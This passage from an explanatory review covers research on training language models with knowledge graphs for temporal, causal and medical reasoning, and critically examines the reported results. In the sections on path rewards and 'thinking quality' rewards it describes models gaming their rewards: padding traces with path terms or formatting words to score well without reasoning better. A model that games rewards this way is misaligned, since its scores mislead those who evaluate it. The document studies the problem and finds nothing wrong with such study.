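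$$\text{score}(c) = \log P(a^* \mid q, c) + \gamma \log \frac{P(a^* \mid q, c)}{\bar P(a' \mid q, c)}$$

Here $c$ is the trace, $q$ is the question with its timeline, $a^*$ is the correct answer, $\bar P(a')$ is the average probability of the wrong answers, and $\gamma$ is a weight. The program chooses a trace with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and the only possible answers are "true" and "false". If the correct answer has a probability of 80% after one trace and 60% after another, the exponentials are 3.2 and 0.9, so the program picks the first trace 78% of the time. It still picks the second sometimes, which keeps the training data varied.

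This test is finer-grained than checking the final answer, but a trace that simply asserted the answer could still do well, as it could with MedReason's filter.

They also altered the graphs. The second stage trains on checked timelines but later has to use timelines from the first stage, which contain mistakes. To prepare it for those mistakes, they removed irrelevant events and replaced relation names with synonyms. They changed all the entity names and moved all the dates by the same amount, so memorised dates don't help the student. If every date moves forward by ten years, Thompson owns the network from 1952 to 1977 and is married from 1957 to 1963, but the durations are still 25 and 6 years.

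The table shows how often the student's answer matched the correct one exactly on their own test set.

| Training | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 55.0% |
| Ordinary traces | 64.6% |
| Timeline added | 67.5% |
| Traces selected by score | 72.3% |
| Altered graphs added | 78.2% |
| Date gaps added | 79.7% |

The timeline alone added 2.9 points, less than the selected traces or the altered graphs. People checked 100 traces from each version and found logical inconsistencies in 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5% after training on selected traces and altered graphs. GPT-4 was not trained on the task, but with the better of two prompts it still had more exact matches than the finished system on four of the five tests.

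### Why names and graph shape matter

Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Test of Time* that changing names does not fully remove the influence of memory, because GPT-3.5's replacement names may still hint at the original entities or create statements that contradict common sense. Their own test avoids this problem by using labels such as E5 and R17.

They show why this matters with a list of Chelsea football coaches. When they asked Gemini Advanced who came before Mauricio Pochettino, it correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a second spell from April to June 2023. When they replaced the names with labels, it missed Lampard's second spell and chose the coach on the next line of the list, who had left in April 2023. This is only one example, but it shows how a model can appear to compare dates when it may only remember the answer.

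The shape of the graph also has a large effect on accuracy. GPT-4 answered 92% of questions correctly on anonymised extracts from Wikidata but only 40% on graphs in which every entity was linked to every other. A student model that does well on timelines from YAGO11k may therefore do much worse on a denser set of events.

### GETER: explaining a forecast

TG-LLM reasons about past events. In *Towards Explainable Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used temporal graphs to train models to forecast events and explain their forecasts. The model receives a possible event, such as one government visiting another on a given date, along with earlier events that connect the two governments. It has to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" and give reasons.

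A program first collects chains of one or two dated events from a window before the forecast date. For an event that occurred, a template states that it will happen and lists the chains as reasoning steps. GPT-4o then rewrites this as a smoother explanation. This is reverse generation, because GPT-4o is given the outcome.

The program creates a "no" example by replacing the second entity so that the event no longer matches any fact in the graph. It creates an "unsure" example by replacing the relation with one that a language model judges neither implied nor contradicted by the original. The five datasets together contain about 61,000 training examples, with events dated to the quarter-hour, day or year.

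Their system, GETER, also gives the student a single vector summarising the graph, placed before the text in the input. A graph neural network, which represents each entity partly through its neighbours, produces this vector from the possible event and the chains. The table shows Mistral 7B's overall F1 scores on three of the datasets after fine-tuning with each kind of input.

| Input | ICEWS14 | GDELT | ICEWS05-15 |
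|---|---|---|---|
| Possible event only | 66.8 | 47.8 | 62.0 |
| Event and written chains | 71.2 | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| Event and graph vector | 72.1 | 68.9 | 77.8 |
| Event, chains and vector | 79.1 | 72.0 | 81.8 |

GPT-4o, which had the chains but no fine-tuning, scored between 37 and 41. Most of GETER's lead over it on ICEWS14 comes from fine-tuning alone, since a student that was given no evidence scored 66.8. That student was especially good at recognising "unsure" examples, with an F1 score of 80.0, and adding the written chains lowered this to 74.3. It had probably learned which combinations of entities and relations looked artificial, and this would not help it forecast real events.

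The vector helped slightly more than the written chains, but a reader can't inspect it, so GETER's explanation may leave out information that influenced the forecast. The order of the written chains made little difference, perhaps because the dates were still included. On ICEWS14, the score was 80.7 with the newest events first and 77.6 in random order.

Jiang and colleagues scored the explanations by their similarity to GPT-4o's reference texts. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap in short runs of words, the Mistral student scored 28.0 without the chains, while GPT-4o scored 22.9 with them. A student can evidently score well by learning how the reference explanations are phrased, even without evidence to explain.

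### Later systems that search by date

GETER's lead author, Zihao Jiang, moved from forecasting to questions about past events in *TKG-Thinker* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). One example question is which country last wanted to negotiate with Yemen before a South African ministry did. The model has to find the date of the ministry's approach, search for earlier approaches, and take the latest of them. TKG-Thinker has separate commands to search before a date, after it, on it or between two dates. The search tool applies the date limit, so the model has to choose the right command and then the right result.

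GPT-4o wrote the training trajectories, and the researchers kept those with a valid format and a correct answer. They fine-tuned the model on these trajectories, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The finished model beat the best earlier system by 7.6 points on MultiTQ and 7.3 on CronQuestions, two sets of questions about temporal graphs. Its lead was 29.7 points on MultiTQ questions that need several facts.

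A later comparison in *CoSTA* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this success depends heavily on the benchmark. TKG-Thinker scored 85.5% on MultiTQ but only 46.0% and 50.8% on two other test sets. Their own system, CoSTA, scored 86.8%, 71.8% and 72.6% on the same three sets with a 4-billion-parameter model.

In CoSTA, one copy of the model divides a question into parts and other copies investigate them, each reading facts in date order. One example question is when Stalin, Roosevelt, and the British prime minister immediately before Attlee were all in office. One copy identifies the prime minister as Churchill. The coordinating copy then takes the latest start date and the earliest end date, as in the overlap formula above. Churchill took office in May 1940 and Roosevelt died in April 1945, so the shared period runs between those dates.

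Liu and colleagues trained CoSTA on successful teacher trajectories and then with reinforcement learning. The trajectories included 2,000 samples for each benchmark, so its scores don't show how well it would handle a new collection of questions. Its advantage was limited to harder questions. In one test set, it scored 76.9% on complex questions, against 67.2% for an earlier system, Temp-R1, but only 82.3% on simple ones, against Temp-R1's 96.0%.

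### When a helpful treatment looks harmful

One event can come before another without causing it. Even a true causal link may not be enough to predict what would happen if someone intervened, which is usually what a doctor needs to know.

A causal graph represents this kind of question. Its nodes are variables, such as whether a patient receives a drug, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, define a confounder as a variable that causes the outcome and is associated with the treatment, but is not a consequence of the treatment. (They are a different group from the one behind KG-SFT.)

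Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered with treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

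The bottom row makes the treatment look harmful, although both severe and mild patients recover more often with it. Severity is a confounder, since it makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely. Severe patients make up 80% of the treated group but only 20% of the untreated group, so the raw comparison is mostly between treated severe patients and untreated mild ones.

To correct for this, the adjustment formula gives both groups the same mixture of patients. If $T$ is treatment, $R$ is recovery and $S$ is severity,

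$$P(R \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_s P(R \mid T=t, S=s)\,P(S=s)$$

The expression $do(T=t)$ means that someone sets the treatment for every patient, as opposed to observing who happened to receive it. The raw comparison uses $P(S=s \mid T=t)$ as its last factor, the share of severe or mild patients within each treatment group. The formula uses their shares among all patients instead. A trace could put the adjustment into words like this:

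> Severe patients are more likely to receive the treatment and less likely to recover, so the comparison must account for severity. Half of all patients are severe. If everyone received the treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points.

A chain of "may cause" triples could not support this calculation. A graph might contain the facts that severe illness leads to treatment and that treatment leads to recovery, but neither fact gives the proportion of patients affected. The confounding route also runs backwards from treatment to severity and then forwards to recovery, so a search that only follows arrows forwards from treatment would miss it. The random walks of Dedhia and colleagues can go backwards, but they treat such a route as another chain of associations,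 not as a reason to adjust for confounding.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce a new error. If the treatment works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who end up with the same blood pressure would hide part of its benefit. The backdoor criterion, the usual rule for choosing what to adjust for, excludes anything the treatment affects. It also requires the chosen variables to block every route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. In the hospital example, adjusting for severity is enough only if no other confounder, such as age, is missing from the graph.

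### CausalDR: drawing the graph, then using it

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the CausalDR dataset to teach models to write out a causal graph and then reason from it. They started with CLADDER, a set of yes-or-no causal questions with graphs and symbolic solutions.

One question concerns a couple and an alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm affects whether the wife does, and both affect whether it rings. The question asks if the husband's action makes ringing more likely, leaving aside its effect on the wife. For this, the trace holds the wife's behaviour at what it would be if the husband did nothing, in which case she sets the alarm 74% of the time. If she doesn't set it, his action raises the chance of ringing from 8% to 41%. If she does, the chance goes from 54% to 86%. The direct effect is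 therefore

$$0.26 \times 0.33 + 0.74 \times 0.32 \approx 0.32$$

or 32 percentage points. But the wife sets the alarm only 24% of the time when the husband does, which partly cancels his effect. Overall, his action raises the chance of ringing only from about 42% to 52%. Two arrows in a row can thus work against a direct arrow between the same variables, and no one could tell this from a list of "affects" relations.

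DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, receives the question and CLADDER's symbolic solution, then writes a list of variables and arrows, an explanation and an answer. The solution reveals the answer. For the alarm question, it ends with the statement that 0.32 is greater than zero. But the teacher did more than copy the solution, because its trace has the correct final calculation and CLADDER's does not. CLADDER's multiplies the wrong numbers, which would give 0.44, but still shows the total as 0.32.

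The filter could not have ensured this, because it checks only whether the final "yes" or "no" is right. DeepSeek-R1 also gets up to 15 attempts, and a model guessing at random would almost certainly pass at least once.

The pipeline produced 6,357 accepted examples. Li and colleagues expanded these to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows in each list while keeping the same reasoning and answer. Shuffling may stop a student model from relying on the order of the list, but it adds no new names, causal structures or questions.

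They fine-tuned four models on the full examples and compared them with versions trained only on the questions and answers. All figures are percentages of correct answers. WIQA asks how changes affect everyday and scientific processes, and HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise false or unsupported statements.

| Student | CLADDER, answers only | CLADDER, graph and trace | WIQA, answers only | WIQA, graph and trace | HaluEval, answers only | HaluEval, graph and trace |
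|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 | 95.3 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.9 | 92.4 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 69.6 | 72.5 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 92.8 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 51.7 |

The gains on CLADDER are large for three of the four models, and Llama's score is slightly above the reported human score of 94.8%. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of drawing a graph, because the answers-only students had no training in working through a calculation, and no student trained on written solutions without a graph.

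Drawing the graph is also easier in CLADDER than in practice. Its questions state every arrow in words, for example that demand has a direct effect on supply and price, so the model mainly has to copy them. Untrained models still make mistakes. On a question about crops, Llama reversed the arrow from yield to supply and left out the one from demand to price. After training, it copied all the arrows correctly. A doctor reading a patient's record has no such list and must work out which arrows belong in the graph.

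WIQA comes closest to testing new wording and new structures, and the results are weak. The 212 test questions exclude those whose correct answer is "no effect", so guessing at random between "more" and "less" would score 50%. No student scored above 56%. HaluEval pairs each false example with a correct one, so chance is again 50%, and the fine-tuned students scored between 48.5% and 54.9%. Scores this close to chance give little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that better causal reasoning reduces hallucination.

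### Five ways to train on the same causal questions

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues compared five training methods on questions from synthetic causal models. A program generates random graphs of ten variables and gives each variable a formula that calculates its probability from the variables that point to it. Some variable names have sensible relations, some are real words with random relations, and some are meaningless strings, as in "noja has a direct effect on axcm". The questions cover seven causal quantities, including the average treatment effect (the 15-point gain in the hospital example).

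The program also calculates each answer to four decimal places and writes a symbolic solution, using a software library to find the variables to adjust for. A correct answer therefore requires both the right number and the right "yes" or "no", which makes it much harder to guess than an answer in CausalDR.

All five methods started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, after a short round of fine-tuning on example solutions:

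- Supervised fine-tuning used 3,500 traces, which DeepSeek-R1 had written with the symbolic solutions in view.
- DPO and KTO, two preference methods, used good and bad traces.
- PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning, used only the questions and final answers. The model wrote its own traces and earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format.

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting models on CaLM, an existing benchmark, and on five altered sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with one average for the two preference methods and another for the two reinforcement learning methods.

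| Test | Starting model | Supervised traces | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 51.0 | 70.2 | 54.9 | 92.8 |
| New wording | 47.0 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 85.7 |
| New wording, type of effect not named | 33.9 | 39.5 | 30.9 | 89.6 |
| Adjustment always needed | 39.2 | 53.9 | 38.6 | 83.7 |
| Two irrelevant facts added | 50.1 | 66.3 | 49.8 | 90.5 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 51.9 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 82.4 |

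GRPO was the best single method, scoring 93.5% on the original questions, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. New wording alone lowered every method's score by six to eight points. When the question no longer named the type of effect, such as "natural indirect effect", the supervised student lost 30.7 points, while the reinforcement learning students lost only 3.2. It seems that the supervised student had learned to match a named effect with a formula and often could not identify the effect without its name.

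It also had trouble choosing what to adjust for. On questions about natural direct effects, like the one about the alarm clock, 43% of its answers went wrong for this reason, compared with 8% of the GRPO student's. Arithmetic errors were rare in both.

The names used in training also affected accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained a GRPO model only on questions with meaningful names, its score on the original questions fell by just 4.4 points, to 89.1%. But on questions that did not name the type of effect, it scored 52.7%, while the model trained on all three kinds of name scored about 91%. Meaningless names probably force a model to use the stated arrows, because it has no other knowledge of how "noja" and "axcm" are related. The medical pipelines train on real diseases and drugs, so a student model can often rely on what it already knows.

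Written traces may still be useful despite these results. The reinforcement learning models had already learned from some example solutions, and that first round raised the original model's score from 27.2% to 51.0%. GRPO also compares several attempts at each question, so its students had much more practice than the supervised student, which saw one trace per question.

The altered tests provide little evidence about larger structures, because none of their graphs has more than eight variables, fewer than the ten used in training. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested complexity more directly. Their graphs also have ten variables, but they grouped the questions by how many of those variables affect the answer. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy most on the more complex questions and reduced errors such as confusing an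 intervention with an observation, the mistake that makes the hospital's treatment look harmful.

The benefit of reinforcement learning depended on how well the model could reason beforehand. For models with 7 billion parameters or more, it beat supervised fine-tuning on questions about observations and interventions, but not on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning on all three types of question, and by the end of training it gave answers without working through the calculation. The supervised models in the main experiment were trained on answers without reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning is better than training on written steps.

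Chen and colleagues also tested their GRPO model on causal benchmarks made by other researchers. On CLADDER, which states the arrows and probabilities much as their own questions do, it scored 71.9%, compared with 57.7% for the original model. On CLEAR, which has no numerical questions, the score rose less, from 43.3% to 47.2%. On CausalProbe-E, it barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.5%.

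## Can the graph also score the model's own reasoning?

In Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments on causal questions, a correct answer in the right format earned the full reward, whatever steps came before it. To score the steps as well, researchers usually need experts or another model to judge them. In January 2026 Kansal and Jha used the graph instead. Each of their training questions comes from a known path in the graph, so a program can check how much of that path appears in the student's trace and give a path reward.

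### Comparing a model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own traces, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires a standard of comparison, because the same score may be good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. PPO, an older method, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the second model. The student attempts each question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others:

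$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the student for differing too much from an earlier version of itself.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a trace has three good steps and one bad step, training encourages or discourages all four equally. Kansal and Jha call their path reward "process supervision", the usual term for rewarding intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* uses that term only for a variant that scores each step separately, which the path reward does not do.

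*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, while Kansal and Jha used two to save memory. With two attempts, the mean is halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so unless the rewards are equal, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however large the gap is. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, two attempts can work as well as 16, because most of the benefit comes from contrasting a better attempt with a worse one. Using two attempts works best when the model succeeds on 30% to 70% of attempts. Outside that range, the two attempts often both succeed or both fail, and a reward for the answer alone cannot separate them.

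### The path reward

Kansal and Jha add two rewards together. The answer reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The path reward depends on coverage, the share of the path's words that appear in the trace:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

$$R_{\text{path}} = \phi \cdot \min\big(1.2 \cdot \text{coverage} + 0.3 \cdot I,\ 1.5\big)$$

$T(P)$ is the set of tokens in the names of the path's entities, and $T(r)$ is the set of tokens in the trace. $I$ is 1 if at least two path tokens appear in the trace and 0 otherwise. $\phi$ lowers the reward for repetitive text. The cap of 1.5 has no effect because coverage cannot exceed 1.

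The path from diabetes mellitus through kidney disease to anaemia has five tokens if each word counts as one. A trace that contains "diabetes", "kidney" and "anaemia" covers three of them, so its path reward before any repetition penalty is 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.02. With a correct answer, the total is 1.12.

A good explanation can earn a lower path reward than sentences that only restate the path. The earlier trace about kidneys and erythropoietin doesn't contain the words "mellitus", "disease" or "anaemia", so it covers at most two words, and only if "kidneys" counts as "kidney". Its path reward is at most 0.78. The template sentences "Diabetes mellitus predisposes to kidney disease. Kidney disease causes anaemia" would earn the full 1.5.

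Kansal and Jha describe the 0.3 bonus as requiring two distinct entities, but the formula counts tokens, so a single entity such as "diabetes mellitus" is enough.

### What the reward overlooks

Suppose a student makes four attempts at the question about the tired patient with diabetes. The table gives each attempt's reward before any repetition penalty, and the advantage it would get if GRPO compared all four.

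| Attempt | Answer reward | Path reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all five path words | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | +1.40 |
| Wrong answer, all five path words | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.22 |
| Right answer, no path words | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.22 |
| Wrong answer, no path words | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.40 |

Training would make the wrong second attempt more likely and the right third attempt less likely. This should be uncommon in practice. A right answer whose trace includes two of the five path words earns 0.88, more than any wrong answer can. Most traces restate the patient's history and go through the options, so they are likely to include at least two. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a later paper from the same research group, removes the problem by setting the path reward to zero whenever the answer is wrong.

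More often, both attempts in a pair have the same answer. Their answer rewards are then equal, so the path reward alone determines which attempt gets +1 and which gets −1. One extra path word can therefore have as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

Coverage also doesn't measure what the trace says about the entities. "Kidney disease causes anaemia", "anaemia causes kidney disease" and "kidney disease does not cause anaemia" all get the same score. A trace could score 1.5 by stating that the patient's anaemia has nothing to do with diabetes mellitus or kidney disease. Kansal and Jha's pseudocode describes a program that extracts triples from the trace and checks them against the path, which would catch some of these errors. But their formula includes only entities, and they write on their project page that "we just compare tokens".

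Some paths also contain entities that are irrelevant to a good answer, such as brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide in the ICD-Bench question about a girl with bone cancer. If this had been a training question, a trace that mentioned both would have scored higher than an otherwise identical one that did not.

Other rewards check how the entities are related. *MedCEG* (2025) scores the entities a trace covers, the correctness of its structure and the completeness of its reasoning chain. It counts whole triples. *Lung-R1* (2026), a system for diagnosing lung disease, gives half its reward for the correct diagnosis, a quarter for medical claims that its graph supports and a quarter for relations that match the graph, including their direction. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a wrong diagnosis with perfect steps would earn 0.5, the same as a correct diagnosis with no supported steps.

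Even a perfect check of triples would measure only whether the graph supports the student model's steps. It would not measure faithfulness, meaning whether the model used those steps to reach its answer, so a student that ignored them could still receive the full reward.

### Results on ICD-Bench

Kansal and Jha fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 19,660 questions from Dedhia and colleagues' pipeline and trained it with reinforcement learning on another 5,000. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy on all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning. They tested both models on ICD-Bench, which comes from the same graph as the training questions.

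The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 83.62%, and the one trained with only supervised fine-tuning scored 75.95%. On four-hop and five-hop questions, which are longer than any in training, the gains were 7.5 and 11.1 points. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts, and point out that the gain grows with the number of hops.

That growth depends almost entirely on the five-hop questions. The overall gain of 7.7 points implies a gain of about 7.4 points on two-hop and three-hop questions together, almost the same as on four-hop questions. The 11.1-point gain on five-hop questions represents only 25 more correct answers out of 225. That gain is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference between gains of 11.1 and 7.5 points could easily be chance.

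The model also did better on five-hop questions than on the benchmark as a whole, answering 89.33% correctly. Kansal and Jha take this as further evidence that it had learned to combine facts, but a likelier explanation is that many of these questions can be answered without following the whole path, as with the one about bone cancer. If the questions required every hop, accuracy would probably fall, because a longer chain gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake. The model with only supervised fine-tuning also did slightly better on five-hop questions than overall, answering about 78% correctly.

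In the same test, the 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy levelled off or fell on longer paths. Both were recent models in January 2026, but OpenAI and Google have since replaced them with stronger ones. Neither had trained on questions from this pipeline, so the comparison favours the smaller model, as the earlier one favoured QwQ-Med-3. Kansal and Jha report no results on MedQA or any other outside examination. QwQ-Med-3 lost its lead over commercial models on that kind of test.

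With a majority vote over 16 attempts, their model also beat QwQ-Med-3, which has more than twice as many parameters. It led by 9.4 points on the hardest of the five difficulty levels and by one to two points on the middle three, but trailed by 2.5 points on the easiest. Because QwQ-32B's mistakes define the difficulty levels, a model built on a different base would tend to show this pattern anyway.

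Kansal and Jha also shuffled the answer options to check whether the model relied on their order. Accuracy fell only from 83.62% to 82.45%. But they moved only the wrong options, so a model that had learned to favour a particular letter would still benefit if correct answers tend to appear under that letter. Moving the correct answer as well would have been a stronger test.

### How much the path reward adds

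The comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model does not isolate the effect of the path reward, because the other model was trained without reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha's tests on Qwen3-8B are more useful for measuring that effect. They fine-tuned the model on the 19,660 questions, then tried different rewards on the remaining 5,000.

| Reward after supervised fine-tuning | ICD-Bench accuracy |
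|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only, 1 or 0 | 79.46% |
| Answer only, 0.1 or −1 | 79.54% |
| Path, plus answer at 1 or 0 | 68.03% |
| Path, plus answer at 0.1 or −1 | 82.20% |
| All four kinds of reward | 55.21% |

The best combination gained 11.3 points over supervised fine-tuning, but rewarding only the answer gained 8.7. The path reward therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement.

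When Kansal and Jha used the path reward alone, it did nearly as well as the answer reward. They conclude that the graph can guide reasoning without any reward for the answer. However, the path normally ends at or near the correct answer, so a reward for naming its entities is partly a reward for naming the answer. Leaving the final entities out of the count would show how much the intermediate ones contribute.

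The fifth and sixth rows are hard to reconcile. Kansal and Jha attribute the 14-point difference to the heavier penalty for wrong answers, which they say encourages the model to explore alternatives. But GRPO subtracts the average reward, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers does matter, but it is 1 in the fifth row and 1.1 in the sixth. This small change affects only how much the answer counts relative to the path. With two attempts per question, it would reverse their ranking only when the wrong attempt's path reward was between 1 and 1.1 higher than the right attempt's.

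The two answer-only rows fit this analysis. Their rewards rank every pair of attempts the same way, and their scores differ by only three questions. A 14-point difference between two almost identical combinations therefore suggests that results vary greatly from run to run, or that the runs differed in some other way. Kansal and Jha give only one score for each combination, so it is hard to be confident in the 2.7 points that the path reward seems to add. Repeating the two best combinations several times would help show whether that gain is real.

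The comparison is also complicated because supervised fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while reinforcement learning adjusted the whole model. When Kansal and Jha limited reinforcement learning to the added parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.75%, lower than with supervised fine-tuning alone. Some of the larger model's gain may therefore come from training all its parameters. A fairer comparison would have continued supervised fine-tuning on the last 5,000 questions, also training all the parameters.

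### Rewarding imitation and tidy writing

Kansal and Jha also tried rewarding the student for using the same words as Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace. They divided the number of distinct words the two traces shared by the number that appeared in either, so extra words lowered the score. Coverage has no such penalty, and a longer trace has more chances to include words from the path.

They describe imitation as the weaker reward, but their results are mixed. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy after reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Every run included the answer reward, and the untrained model scored 64.98%.

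| Training questions | Path and answer | Imitation and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67.51% | 68.03% | 69.36% |
| 10,000 | 64.24% | 65.74% | 67.56% |
| 24,660 | 68.41% | 65.77% | 70.18% |

The path reward beat imitation only with the full set of questions, and the answer reward alone beat both at every size. Kansal and Jha did not report a run that added only imitation to the answer reward after supervised fine-tuning, so imitation and the path reward cannot be compared directly in the setting where the path reward did best.

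None of these runs reached the 70.86% that supervised fine-tuning achieved. The largest took 65 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 12 hours for 5,000 questions. Kansal and Jha therefore fine-tuned first and kept the reinforcement learning stage small. They argue that a model has to learn the facts of a field before it can learn to combine them. The results are consistent with that, but fine-tuning also teaches the model how Gemini writes its reasoning, which could help without adding any facts.

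The last of the four rewards was for "thinking quality". Half of it depended on writing more than 20 characters, and the rest on using numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". A student can earn this reward without reasoning any better, and Kansal and Jha found that it often led to this kind of reward hacking. When they combined all four rewards, accuracy fell to 55.21%, almost ten points below the untrained model. They suggest that the rewards conflicted or that the model exploited them. The path reward is harder to exploit than the thinking-quality reward because the student has to produce the right medical terms for each question.

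### Judging paths and diagnosing patients

*Brittleness and Promise* (September 2025) gives a less favourable picture of graph-based rewards. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues trained models to judge whether a path through UMLS led to the correct diagnosis for a patient. They reasoned that checking an explanation is often easier than finding one, and that learning to check might also make a model better at diagnosis.

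They used daily notes on intensive-care patients, along with the diagnoses physicians had recorded. A program found medical terms in each note and followed paths of up to two hops through the graph. A path counted as valid if it ended at a recorded diagnosis. In the main task, the model had to pick the one valid path from ten. The researchers tried several kinds of training, including GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for any other. They then gave the models new notes and asked for the patients' diagnoses.

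The table shows two of the trained versions of each model. The ROUGE-L scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the output matches the reference text, including word order. "Merged" means the researchers averaged the parameters of two fine-tuned models, and "explanations" means the model also learned to write a teacher's reasons for choosing a path.

| Model | Training | Choosing a path | Diagnosis |
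|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Merged | 62.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning and GRPO | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Choosing between two paths | 52.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Explanations and GRPO | 76.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Choosing between two paths | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Explanations and GRPO | 84.4 | 22.2 |

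For both Qwen models, the version that was better at choosing paths was worse at diagnosis. Qwen3-8B improved greatly on its untrained score, but direct training on diagnosis raised the score further, to 22.2. The untrained score was so low that much of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

The models had trouble even with small changes to the task. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 at choosing between two paths before training, but only 33.3 after it was fine-tuned on choosing among ten. It had apparently learned the format of the ten-path task and lost some of its ability to do the two-path one. Diagnosis is a larger change, because the model has to name the patient's conditions itself instead of picking from a list.

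Requiring exact wording also caused problems. In one task, the model had to supply the next entity on a path and wrote "hyperkalemia", the medical term for too much potassium in the blood. This did not match the graph's label, "K excess", although the two mean the same thing. Kansal and Jha's formula has a similar weakness, since a trace that mentions "renal failure" gets no credit for "kidney disease". A program could avoid this by accepting any synonym that UMLS lists for the entity.

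The results were better on 251 diagnostic questions from MedQA. With the best path training, Qwen3-8B rose from 44.2% to 57.0% and Gemma-7B from 31.1% to 43.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B answered only three more questions correctly. Training directly on MedQA questions brought both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B to 50.6%, which is below the path-trained score for Qwen3-8B and above it for Gemma-7B. More of the path training may have carried over to MedQA because choosing among four answers is more like choosing among ten paths than writing a diagnosis is.

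Khatwani and colleagues still see some promise in GRPO. They credit it with raising the average score of Qwen2.5-7B's written diagnoses, as rated by another language model, from 2.68 to 2.79. But in their table, the 2.79 belongs to the merged model, which had no GRPO training. The GRPO version had the lowest diagnosis score of the Qwen2.5-7B models they tested.

Kansal and Jha reply that these models lacked a training curriculum that builds from single facts to combinations of them, and that their own method overcomes the problem. Khatwani and colleagues also list curriculum learning as a possible remedy. But the studies differ in much more than the curriculum. Kansal and Jha rewarded their model for answering questions, then tested it on more questions of the same kind. Khatwani and colleagues rewarded their models for judging paths, then had them write diagnoses from hospital notes. Testing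 Kansal and Jha's finished model on the same notes would show whether its gains carry over to diagnosis, and training a second model without the one-hop questions would show whether the curriculum was responsible.

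## Can the graph be extracted from a textbook, and what do its errors do?

Most fields have textbooks but nothing like UMLS, which experts have spent decades building. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (May 2026), Jake Stephen and Niraj Jha extracted a graph from the textbook *Principles of Neural Science* and used the graph to train a 14-billion-parameter model. On questions from the same graph, the model outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models.

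### From passages to triples

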